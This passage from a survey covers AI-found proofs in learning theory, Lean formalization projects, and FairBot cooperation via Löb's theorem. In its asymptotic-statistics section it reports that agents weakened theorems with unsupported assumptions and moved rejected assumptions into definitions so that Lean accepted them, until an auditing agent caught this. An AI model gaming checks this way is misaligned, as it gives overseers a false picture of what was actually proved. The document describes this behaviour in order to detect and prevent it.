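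Like the 2016 scheme, the new one reconstructs the labels by a vote among rules in the class. The difficulty is telling the reconstructor which rules vote. Before seeing any data, the compressor and reconstructor agree on an order for all the rules. The compressor then keeps a set P of sample points. Among the rules that label P in the same way, only the first in the order gets a vote, so the reconstructor can work out the voters from P without any labels. There are at most (|P| + 1)^d voters, because a class of VC dimension d can label the points of P in at most that many ways.

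The votes also need weights. The compressor starts with equal weights and finds the sample point where the most weight falls on the wrong label. It records this point with its correct label, lowers the weight of the voters that got it wrong, and repeats. After O(d log d) rounds, the average of the weights gives a vote that is right on the entire sample. The reconstructor recomputes the same weights from the recorded points. This works if some weighting of the voters puts at most a quarter of the weight on the wrong label at every sample point.

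The hardest part is choosing P so that such a weighting exists. The proof starts with P empty, so there is a single cell, and puts all the probability on one rule that fits the sample. Each round moves probability within the cells towards rules that come earlier in the order, while letting the error at each sample point grow only slightly. The process stops if the voters then hold at least 1/4 of the probability, or if one last batch of points brings them to that level. Otherwise, on the order of d log d points are added to P. These split the cells and raise the entropy of the cell probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, by at least 1/128 of a bit. But the entropy cannot exceed d log₂(|P| + 1), which grows much more slowly than the number of rounds. The process must therefore stop after on the order of d log d rounds, with about d² log² d points in P. The error at each sample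 point is then at most 1/16, and dividing this by the voters' share of at least 1/4 gives the required limit of 1/4.

The proof came from Cogentic, a system that coordinates several AI agents, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. Its instructions set three levels of success: the full conjecture up to logarithmic factors, a polynomial bound, or any bound less than exponential. They contained no hints about methods. Cogentic first found a scheme whose size grew roughly like d^16, then reduced the exponent to 6, 3 and finally 2, at a total cost of about $344. People simplified the proof, improved the explanation and connected it to earlier work. Warmuth, who had posed the problem, and Moran, who had proved the previous best bound, are among the paper's authors and so share responsibility for the proof.

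The low cost may not be typical of such problems. With a similar budget for each, GPT-6 Astra solved only two of 68 hard Erdős problems. Cogentic also missed its highest target, the full conjecture.

Nobody knows a class of yes-or-no rules that needs more than d labeled examples, so the conjecture may well be true. Floyd and Warmuth suggested approaching it by enlarging a class to one of a special kind that is known to compress well. That approach failed when Chase and colleagues proved in 2024 that the enlargement can make the VC dimension exponentially larger. In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (March 2026), Liu and Li announced a linear bound for a related problem, in which a teacher chooses examples that identify a rule to a learner. This does not settle the compression conjecture, because a teacher can choose examples from the whole domain, while a compressor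 has to use the sample it receives. When there are infinitely many possible labels, the size of a compression scheme sometimes has to grow with the sample size m. Pabbaraju shows that some classes of DS dimension d need on the order of d log m examples.

### An expert-led proof about compression

A compression scheme is called proper if the reconstructor always returns a member of the class. A reconstructor that takes a majority vote among members may not do this. For example, among the intervals from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 0 to 3, a majority contains 0.5 and a majority contains 2.5, but only one interval contains 1.5, so the points that win the vote do not form an interval. Ben-David and colleagues asked in 2017 whether proper schemes exist, and Chernikov proved in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026) that every class of finite VC dimension has one. Its size is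 exponential in the VC dimension, and whether a polynomial size is possible remains open.

Chernikov did much more of the mathematics than the people who ran Cogentic. Chernikov had known the question since 2023, looked for a counterexample at first, and proved a special case by hand. In the summer of 2026 GPT-5.6 helped with another special case, but further direct prompting of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 "yielded little". Progress resumed when Chernikov thought of applying a decomposition theorem from model theory, a branch of logic. With GPT-6, this led to a proof that needed an extra assumption. Chernikov later removed the assumption with help from GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, then substantially reworked the whole argument.

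### Who checked the results

| Problem | Date | AI system | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size for a convex gradient-descent curve (already solved by people) | August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Bubeck, by hand |
| COLT 2012 network problem (main part) | November 2025 | GPT-5 in a harness | Authors, by hand, plus a simulation |
| Learning curves of maximum likelihood (normal and gamma distributions) | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro and an unreleased version | Authors, by hand |
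| Examples needed with more than two labels | April 2026, revised November | ChatGPT, as an aid | Author |
| Polynomial sample compression | November 2026 | Cogentic on Gemini 4 Carbon | Authors, who also simplified the proof |
| Proper sample compression | November 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, led by an expert | Author, who also reworked the proof |

None of the papers mentions a Lean proof when describing its use of AI. The papers' proofs are short enough for specialists to read, unlike the millions of lines behind the Riemann hypothesis, and the specialists rewrote them in a way that made them easier for others to follow. But readers have to trust that the specialists missed no errors.

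In four of the six cases, people were testing a model built by their own employer, OpenAI or Google. Their reports describe successes and don't count the learning-theory problems that the same systems failed to solve. The table is therefore good evidence that AI can solve such problems, but a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

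## How much of learning theory can a proof assistant already state and prove?

Lean projects have proved the main theorem about VC dimension, several standard tools for bounding a learner's error, and some central results about how estimates behave as data accumulate. Most of this work is recent and sits outside Mathlib, in separate libraries whose definitions don't always agree.

### Mathlib and the older projects

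Mathlib supplies the probability theory that the Lean projects build on, including integration, independence and basic inequalities. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, date Mathlib's measure theory to around 2019. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, one of the main tools of learning theory, was added to Mathlib only in 2025. It limits how far a sum of bounded random steps can stray from its mean.

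In 2021 Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues proved in Lean that threshold rules on a line, also called decision stumps, are PAC learnable. The proof takes a paragraph on paper, but it assumes that the samples leading a learner to pick a bad threshold form a measurable set. Only measurable sets have probabilities, so one has to prove this before asking how likely a bad choice is. Textbooks usually skip this step, and it has caused difficulties in nearly every later project.

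Other proof assistants have results that Lean lacked for years. In Rocq (formerly Coq), Bagnall and Stewart proved a generalization bound in 2019, but only for finite classes of rules. Isabelle has a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that every learner fails on some task. It has also had McDiarmid's inequality, a standard tool, since 2023. These proofs don't transfer directly to Lean. Sonoda and colleagues used the Isabelle version of McDiarmid's inequality to check the form of their own statement, then proved the inequality again in Lean.

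### Rademacher complexity

Bounds based on VC dimension cover the worst possible distribution and apply to yes-or-no rules. Sonoda and colleagues formalized a bound that adapts to the data and also works for real-valued functions. It uses the Rademacher complexity of a class F on a sample x₁, …, x_n:

$$\widehat R_n(F)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{\sigma\in\{-1,1\}^n}\;\sup_{f\in F}\left|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\sigma_k f(x_k)\right|.$$

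Each σ is a list of random signs, and the supremum measures how well the best function in the class can match them. A class that can match pure noise can also fit accidents of the sample. Let R_n(F) be the average of this quantity over samples, and suppose that no function in F ever exceeds b in absolute value. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n f(x_k)-\mathbb E f(x)\right|\le 2R_n(F)+b\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

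For example, consider the class of functions that take the dot product of an input vector and a weight vector, both of length at most 1. Sonoda and colleagues also proved that this class has Rademacher complexity at most 1/√n for n data points. With 10,000 data points and 95% confidence, the sample average of every such function is therefore within about 0.045 of its true average, regardless of the vectors' dimension.

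The proof compares the sample with a second, hypothetical one. Swapping a data point between the two samples flips the sign of its contribution without changing any probabilities, so the proof can introduce random signs. This step bounds the expected largest deviation by 2R_n(F). Changing one data point moves the largest deviation by at most 2b/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality it is rarely far above its mean.

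The gap in the textbook argument is again measurability. The largest deviation is a supremum over the whole class, which may not be measurable when the class is uncountable. Sonoda and colleagues first proved the theorem for countable classes. They then extended it to classes whose functions vary continuously with a parameter, where the supremum over all parameters equals the supremum over a countable dense set, such as the rationals among the reals. The true averages must also vary continuously, which requires the bound b and a mild condition on the parameter space. Sonoda and colleagues could not find these conditions stated together in the standard texts.

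People did most of this work by hand over more than two years. At first, language models produced code for an older version of Lean. From mid-2025 they helped with routine tasks such as converting between number types, but they could not reliably write full proofs.

### AI4SLT and Dudley's entropy integral

AI did much more of the writing in the next project. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) describe about 30,000 lines of Lean that they produced in about 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Code running Opus 4.5. They aimed for a sharper kind of bound, which controls only the functions close to the best one in a class instead of every function in it. This often gives a much smaller error.

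This requires two tools. The first is Gaussian concentration. Let X be a list of independent standard normal numbers, and let f change by at most L times the distance its input moves. Then

$$\Pr\big(|f(X)-\mathbb E f(X)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

The length of a vector X is a Lipschitz function of X with constant L = 1. If the coordinates of X are independent standard Gaussians, its length differs from the average length by 3 or more at most about 2% of the time, whether X has ten coordinates or a million. Textbooks often prove a key step of the general bound only for smooth functions and omit the argument that extends it to other Lipschitz functions. Zhang and colleagues had to formalize that argument in full.

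The second tool is Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the expected maximum of many related random quantities. Suppose that each point t of a set s has a random value X_t. The bound is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{t\in s}X_t\Big]\le 12\sqrt2\,\sigma\int_0^D\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon.$$

Here N(ε) is the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover s, and D is at least the largest distance between two points of s. The values must be sub-Gaussian, meaning the difference between X_t and X_u is no more spread out than a normal variable whose standard deviation is σ times the distance from t to u. In learning theory, the points are functions in the class, and X_t measures how well the function t fits the noise.

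An example is the process X_t = tZ on the interval from 0 to 1, where Z is a standard normal random variable, so σ = 1. One ball of radius ε covers the interval if ε is at least 0.5, but two are needed if ε is 0.25 and five if it is 0.1. The integral is about 0.54 and the bound is about 9, while the true expected maximum is 0.4. The bound is useful mainly for its growth rate. In r dimensions, log N(ε) grows in proportion to r, so the bound grows like √r.

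The proof, known as chaining, covers s with balls of radius D/2, D/4, D/8 and so on. It reaches each point by a chain of shorter and shorter steps between ball centers. Only finitely many steps are possible at each scale, so one can bound the largest, and adding these bounds over all scales gives the integral.

According to Zhang and colleagues, textbook versions of the bound often omit integrability conditions or hide the constant. Formalizing it in Lean introduces other risks. For example, their definition of entropy, log N(ε), returns 0 when no finite number of balls can cover the set, much as Mathlib gives the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1. Without an assumption that rules this case out, the bound could be zero for an enormous set.

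### People's share of the work in AI4SLT

People planned the proofs and split them into lemmas, and the agent filled them in. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the agent proved about 15% of the declarations on its own, 30% from a sketch and 40% from a full proof in ordinary language. People had to intervene for the remaining 15%. Vague instructions failed about 70% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 15% for a detailed document that listed the relevant lemmas and a proof plan. Extending one inequality took four versions of that document. These figures describe a model from late 2025, and newer models may not need the list of lemmas.

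The agent also worked on three false statements that several rounds of its own review did not catch. One required control over how fast the covering number grows, which the assumptions did not provide. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person constructed a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues now treat a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement.

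Another of the paper's statements, about linear regression, is too weak. For n observations, noise of standard deviation σ and a data matrix of rank r, the prose version bounds the mean squared error of the fitted values by C₁σ²r/n, with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r). Readers will assume that C₁ and C₂ are the same for every regression problem, but the Lean statement printed in the paper introduces them after the problem, so they may depend on it. This makes the Lean statement almost empty. In any single problem, even a terrible estimator satisfies the bound with probability as close to 1 as one likes if C₁ is large enough, and a small enough C₂ makes the required probability lower than that. The same mistake in a definition of PAC learnability would be to put the sample size after the distribution. The proof appears to give constants that work for every regression problem, so introducing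 them before the problem should repair the statement.

### The Formal Learning Theory Kernel

The *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* is a library, not a proof-checking kernel, with 354 theorems in 21,522 lines. It concerns which classes can be learned at all, and its central result is that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. People guided an AI-driven proof search that started from a typed outline with 42 nodes.

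The library also covers two other definitions of learning and proves that the three differ. In online learning, the learner predicts one label at a time, sees the right answer after each prediction, and tries to limit its mistakes. In Gold-style learning, the learner sees an endless stream of examples and must eventually settle on the correct rule. Thresholds on a line, for example, are easy to learn in the PAC sense, but in online learning an opponent can keep choosing a point between the known 1s and the known 0s and declare the learner's prediction wrong, for any number of rounds.

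The front page of the *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* describes one result as "correcting Krapp-Wirth 2024", a paper by Lothar Sebastian Krapp and Laura Wirth on the measurability assumptions behind the main theorem. According to the project's blueprint, however, the paper is correct but one of its assumptions is stronger than necessary. The standard proof considers the event that some rule has very different error rates on two samples. Krapp and Wirth assume that this event is a Borel set, one that can be built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The Kernel assumes only that the event differs from a Borel set by a set of probability zero, which is enough to give it a probability.

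The Kernel shows that the difference is real with a very simple class. For a set A of real numbers, the class contains the rule that always answers 0 and, for each a in A, the rule that answers 1 only at a. Suppose two samples contain one point each, x and y, both with true label 0. Some rule is wrong about y and right about x exactly when y is in A and differs from x. For a fixed x outside A, this happens exactly when y is in A, so the bad event can be Borel only if A is.

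Some analytic sets, which are continuous images of Borel sets, are not Borel themselves, but each differs from a Borel set only by a set of probability zero. If A is such a set, the Kernel's theorem covers the class but Krapp and Wirth's version does not. The blueprint acknowledges that classes like this hardly ever arise in practice, so "refining" would be a fairer word than "correcting".

The prose accompanying the Lean code can also be wrong. The Kernel formalizes the 2016 exponential bound on sample compression, but the blueprint's proof sketch begins by embedding any class in one of a special kind with the same VC dimension, an approach that Chase and colleagues ruled out. The Lean proof uses a different approach, so the error is confined to the sketch.

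### Asymptotic statistics and hidden assumptions

*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest of these projects, a library of about 80,700 lines in 151 files. Asymptotic statistics studies how estimates behave as the sample size n grows without limit. One of the library's five main theorems, the convolution theorem, concerns estimators that behave stably under small changes to the true parameter. It shows that their error, multiplied by √n, tends to a particular normal variable plus independent noise. The normal part is the same for all of these estimators, so none can have a limiting variance smaller than that of the normal part.

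A manager agent and seven kinds of specialist agent wrote the code, all running in Claude Code with Opus 4.7. An axiom audit misses two ways an agent can get around a step it can't prove. The agent may add the step to the theorem as an assumption, which Wei and colleagues call hypothesis laundering, or hide the assumption inside a definition, which they call definition drift.

To prevent this, an Auditor agent compares each assumption with the project's source, van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*. It sorts the assumptions into four tiers:

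- those the book states, with a quotation and page number;
- those Lean needs to express the mathematics;
- those the book implies, as when "covariance matrix" presupposes that variances are finite;
- those with no basis in the book.

The agents must try to remove anything in the last tier by finding another proof, and only the user can approve an exception. The full audit has seven checks. Two are mechanical and detect `sorry` and extra axioms. The others compare the assumptions, conclusion, technical constraints and definitions with the source, and test whether all the assumptions can hold at once. A program detects what has changed, and the Auditor judges whether the change is faithful.

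The audit found four unsupported assumptions that the agents had added to a theorem about the worst-case risk of an estimator. The theorem applies to any bowl-shaped loss function, but one of the assumptions required the loss to be coercive, meaning that it grows without limit as the error grows. This narrowed the theorem, because a loss that is always zero counts as bowl-shaped but isn't coercive. The agents removed all four assumptions by returning to an argument closer to the book's.

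In another case, agents moved two rejected assumptions from the theorem into the definitions it used. The assumptions no longer appeared in the theorem's statement, and Lean accepted the change. The Auditor compared the definitions with the book's and rejected them too. The agents eventually had to rebuild the proof on a different construction.

The comparison also showed that van der Vaart's textbook states the risk theorem for every estimator and every bowl-shaped loss, but adds two assumptions at the start of the proof. The Lean theorem includes both assumptions, so it is narrower than the printed statement but matches what the book proves.

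The Auditor is also a language model, so people may need to review its verdicts. The quotations make that review much easier. A similar comparison of conclusions might have caught the misplaced constants in *AI4SLT*. But the method needs a trusted text, and a researcher proposing a new definition doesn't have one.

### Do the libraries fit together?

Several of these projects have separately proved overlapping results. Sonoda and colleagues have their own version of Dudley's bound, and another library, FormalSLT (*Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*), has one for finite approximations. FormalSLT contains 33,427 lines, mostly about finite classes of rules, and also proves McDiarmid's inequality, which Sonoda and colleagues had already proved.

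Libraries can use similar names for different definitions. In the library of Sonoda and colleagues, the balls that determine a covering number must have their centers in the set they cover. In *AI4SLT*, the centers can be anywhere in the surrounding space. For the points 0 and 1 on a line and balls of radius 0.5, the first definition gives a covering number of 2 and the second gives 1, because a ball centered at 0.5 covers both points. Doubling the radius converts between the definitions, but someone has to prove the conversion before anyone can use results from one library in the other.

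Different software versions are another obstacle. The Kernel uses Lean 4.29.0-rc6 and FormalSLT uses 4.30.0-rc2, each with a different snapshot of Mathlib, so anyone who wants to use both would first have to update at least one. Agents could probably do much of this work, but people would still need to agree on which definitions to share. Moving the general-purpose parts into Mathlib would settle that question, and Wei and colleagues consider a substantial part of their library suitable.

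### What agent foundations would need

Most theorems in these libraries assume independent data from a fixed distribution. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so agent foundations needs other parts of learning theory. These include regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than the best strategy in some comparison set, and reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards. They also include Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, and credal sets, which use a set of probability distributions instead of one. Credal sets could help when realizability fails, as it does for Emmy.

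Singular learning theory deals with models in which some changes to the parameters leave the predictions unchanged. In a neural network, for example, a unit's input weights have no effect if its output weight is zero. Three of the five main theorems that Wei and colleagues formalized exclude such models by assuming that the Fisher information, a measure of how well data distinguish nearby parameters, is nonsingular.

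"Not searched" in the table leaves open whether a formal version exists.

| Topic | Formal work found |
|---|---|
| Regret bounds | The *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* covers online learning and uses multiplicative weights, a standard low-regret method, in its compression proof. General regret bounds: not searched |
| Reinforcement learning | Rocq: convergence of value iteration and policy iteration, two basic planning algorithms, and a stochastic approximation theorem, listed by Sonoda and colleagues. Lean: a 2025 project cited by Zhang and colleagues |
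| Solomonoff induction | Not searched |
| Credal sets | Not searched |
| Singular learning theory | Not searched. Three main theorems of Wei and colleagues exclude singular models |

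## Can a proof assistant handle computability and agents that reason about proofs?

Lean can already check the classical theory behind agents that reason about proofs: the limits of computation, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and provability logic, which describes what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Agent foundations needs this theory because many of its agents are programs, and some predict one another by searching for proofs. If the search has no limit, a simple calculation can often determine what two such programs will do. Analyzing programs that have limited time, hold uncertain beliefs, or learn from experience requires further mathematics.

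### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

A cautious program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies get 2 points each, and neither player can gain by switching to another program. But if someone adds a comment to one of the programs, they no longer match and both defect. If both programs instead try to simulate their opponent, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes.

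*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can express statements about programs and proofs because any text can be encoded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

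Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Each program's decision seems to depend on the other's, and when Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, none of them got it right at first.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for the statement that Peano arithmetic proves P. This is itself a statement of arithmetic, since it claims that a number encoding such a proof exists. Löb's theorem is that if arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P. In symbols, with ⊢ for "arithmetic proves",

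$$\text{if}\quad \vdash \Box P \to P,\quad\text{then}\quad \vdash P.$$

This is surprising because □P → P looks harmless whatever P is. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof, or that arithmetic is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic could prove this claim, it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent arithmetic therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem also limits an agent that wants to trust a successor with the same axioms. If the agent could prove □P → P for every P, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

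The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- if arithmetic proves P, it also proves □P;
- arithmetic proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q);
- arithmetic proves □P → □□P.

It also uses a self-referential sentence S, constructed by Gödel's methods, that is provably equivalent to □S → P. Suppose that □S holds. The equivalence then gives □(□S → P), and the third fact gives □□S. By the second fact, these together give □P. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves □S → □P. If it also proves □P → P, then it proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S, so it proves S. By the first fact it also proves □S, and therefore P.

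### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. Let P be the statement that both cooperate, A ∧ B. If P is provable, then so are A and B separately, and each program finds the proof it is looking for:

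$$\Box(A\wedge B)\;\Rightarrow\;\Box A\wedge\Box B\;\Rightarrow\;B\wedge A.$$

Arithmetic can prove this too, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it proves P, and both programs cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument does not depend on the two programs having the same code, so they may be written in different programming languages or even use somewhat different axioms. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on groups of AI agents, repeats the derivation for its own setting.

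The result depends on which outcome the programs try to prove. Suppose two programs each defect if they can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The same argument, with "both defect" in place of P, shows that they both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against CooperateBot.

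For this extra test, PrudentBot needs the additional axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove false statements of this kind, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself.

### How a computer can settle a contest

Barasz and colleagues call FairBot, PrudentBot and similar programs modal agents, because a formula of provability logic describes what each one does. The formula can contain "and", "or", "not" and the box □, and it mentions an opponent's actions only inside a box. FairBot's formula is □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot).

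A computer can compute what two modal agents do by evaluating their formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □X counts as true if X was true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed statement is true there.

| Program | Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot | DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
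| PrudentBot | FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

The last column gives the programs' real behavior, which can differ from their behavior at level 0. For example, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 only because its boxed statement is trivially true there. DefectBot defects at level 0, so the boxed statement is false from level 1 onward.

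The calculation always ends because a boxed statement that becomes false stays false at all higher levels, so the formulas' boxed statements can change only a limited number of times. When none of them changes from one level to the next, nothing will change again. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked the paper's results.

Provability logic can also answer general questions, such as whether □A → A holds for every A. The standard system of provability logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. If a formula is not a theorem of GL, it fails in some finite model. Such a model is a diagram of worlds connected by arrows, where □A is true at a world if A is true at every world the arrows from it lead to. For example, □A → A fails in a model with a single world, no arrows, and A false. A computer can therefore alternate between checking proofs and checking finite models until it finds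 a proof of the formula or a model in which it fails. This makes GL decidable, meaning an algorithm can tell which formulas are theorems.

Robert Solovay's 1976 completeness theorem shows that GL proves exactly the general laws of provability that Peano arithmetic can prove. Replacing the letters in a GL formula with statements of arithmetic, and reading □ as "Peano arithmetic proves", turns the formula into a sentence of arithmetic. The formula is a theorem of GL exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every sentence produced this way.

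Peano arithmetic is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether the theory proves it. GL avoids this problem because its formulas can't mention particular numbers or programs. That restriction also prevents a modal agent from testing whether its opponent's code is identical to its own.

No algorithm can predict the outcome of every game between arbitrary programs. Given any program M, one can write a player that runs M and cooperates once M halts. Predicting whether this player ever cooperates means predicting whether M ever halts. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve in general.

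### Proof searches with a limit

FairBot may have to search infinitely many proofs before it defects, so no physical computer can run it. Critch studied a version that searches only proofs of up to k characters. The argument for cooperation must then account for proof length, because a proof that another proof exists has a length of its own.

Write □ₙP for the statement that P has a proof of at most n characters. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable function that grows fast enough. Critch proved that if

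$$\vdash \forall k,\;\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k),$$

then there is a number K such that arithmetic proves p(k) for every k above K. In an efficient proof system, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k, which is roughly the number of digits in k. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. Here f(k) = k, which grows much faster than log k, so the programs cooperate once k is large enough.

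The result also covers two different programs, as long as each acts on somewhat longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. In an efficient proof system, an extra allowance of a little over 6ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent with ℓ characters of code, or about six million characters for a 1,000-character opponent.

Critch does not calculate how large k has to be. Checking every text of up to k characters takes time that grows exponentially with k, so the theorem shows that this kind of cooperation is computable but not that it is practical.

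Suppose that two of these FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither printed move can affect the other, yet a program would not do better by printing "defect", because it would then have different code and its opponent would not have found a proof that it cooperates. Critch argues that a theory of decisions based only on what an action causes misses this link between a program's code and its opponent's move.

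### What modal agents leave out

Each modal agent follows a fixed formula, has perfect access to its opponent's code, and does not learn from experience. Barasz and colleagues list several other extensions as open problems, including agents with probabilistic beliefs and games with more than two players. They note that three programs might have trouble agreeing on how to divide a prize even if each could read the others' code.

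There is also no best modal agent. If two modal agents behave differently against another modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. The paper leaves open whether some weaker definition of "best" would rule out such cases without becoming trivial.

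Some programs use randomness instead of proofs. One called εGroundedFairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε steps on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers how different programs that achieve cooperation fare against one another.

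Agent foundations has other tools for uncertainty. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of randomized programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text, underlies AIXI's preference for simple worlds. None of these can be expressed in GL, which has no probabilities or program lengths.

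### What people have formalized

Mathlib has included partial recursive functions since 2018. These are the functions that a program can compute, including those for which the program never finishes on some inputs. It also contains a proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

Most of the provability results in Lean come from a separate project called Foundation. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) describes the project. Foundation had complete proofs of both incompleteness theorems on September 4, 2024, and of Solovay's theorem on April 6, 2025. Saitou and Noguchi state that these proofs contained no AI-generated code at the time. People have since used AI for some of the project's other proofs in modal and provability logic.

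Work on the incompleteness theorems in proof assistants goes back to Natarajan Shankar in 1986. Later versions in Rocq and Isabelle did not give a complete proof within arithmetic. Russell O'Connor's version assumed some facts needed for the second theorem, while Lawrence Paulson's used finite sets instead of numbers. Saitou and Noguchi knew of no earlier formal proof of Solovay's theorem.

The second incompleteness theorem is hard to formalize because it concerns what a theory can prove about its own proofs. A direct approach would require working in Lean with one formal system inside another. Saitou and Noguchi avoided much of this by reasoning about models of arithmetic, the structures in which its axioms hold. They also proved Löb's theorem for any notion of provability that satisfies the three facts in the proof above, then showed that the standard notion satisfies them.

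Some reasonable-looking definitions of provability do not satisfy all three derivability conditions. In J. Barkley Rosser's definition, a proof of P counts only if no smaller number encodes a proof of not-P. If arithmetic is consistent, the same statements are provable under this definition as under the usual one. Yet arithmetic can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, so Löb's theorem fails for this definition. If someone used it to define FairBot in Lean, the kernel would accept the definition, but the argument for cooperation would no longer work.

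Foundation has most of what is needed to prove in Lean that two FairBots cooperate. It includes Löb's theorem and a theorem that gives several sentences that refer to one another, which could be used to define the two programs. It also has the fixed-point theorem of GL, which Barasz and colleagues use to show that contests between modal agents have definite outcomes.

HOL Light, another proof assistant, is more convenient for checking automatically whether a formula is a theorem of GL. Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi used it to prove that GL is complete for finite models (*A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021)). They also built a search procedure that can prove simple formulas automatically (*Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022)). Foundation has a similar procedure and a proof that it always finishes, but Saitou and Noguchi report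 that Lean users can't run it as a tactic.

Foundation also has some results about the length of proofs, which matter for programs that search only up to a limit. For example, a sentence can be equivalent to the claim that it has no proof with a code number below N. Such a sentence is true, and arithmetic can prove it by checking every number below N, but every proof of it has a code number of at least N. A program that stops searching before N would therefore not find a proof. Saitou and Noguchi regard these results as a first step towards a theory of feasible proofs. Critch's theorem would also need the three facts in versions that track proof length.

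The project does not yet cover reflection principles, which assert that what a theory proves is true. They would be useful for studying agents that trust their successors.

In the table, "not searched" again leaves open whether a formal version exists.

| Topic | Formal work found |
|---|---|
| Partial recursive functions and the halting problem | Lean (Mathlib), since 2018 |
| Incompleteness theorems | Lean (Foundation), September 2024. Earlier versions in Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light |
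| Löb's theorem | Lean (Foundation), Isabelle and Rocq |
| Completeness of GL for finite models | HOL Light, 2021, and Lean (Foundation) |
| Solovay's theorem | Lean (Foundation), April 2025 |
| Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem | Not searched |
| Logical induction | Not searched |
| Reflective oracles | Not searched |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Not searched |

### Hilbert's tenth problem and new results in computability

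Like learning theory, computability has agreed definitions, and AI has solved open problems in it. The best known is Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which OpenAI's model settled in October 2026. The 1970 proof for whole numbers turns any program into a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could tell which equations have whole-number solutions would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

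Mathematicians later extended this negative answer to many other number systems. According to Koymans and Pagano's *Hilbert’s tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026), it holds for every infinite system that one can build from finitely many elements by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The fractions cannot be built this way, because any finite list of fractions has only finitely many primes in its denominators, and these operations never introduce a new one. If none of the denominators is divisible by 7, for example, one can never reach 1/7. The October result settled the case of the fractions.

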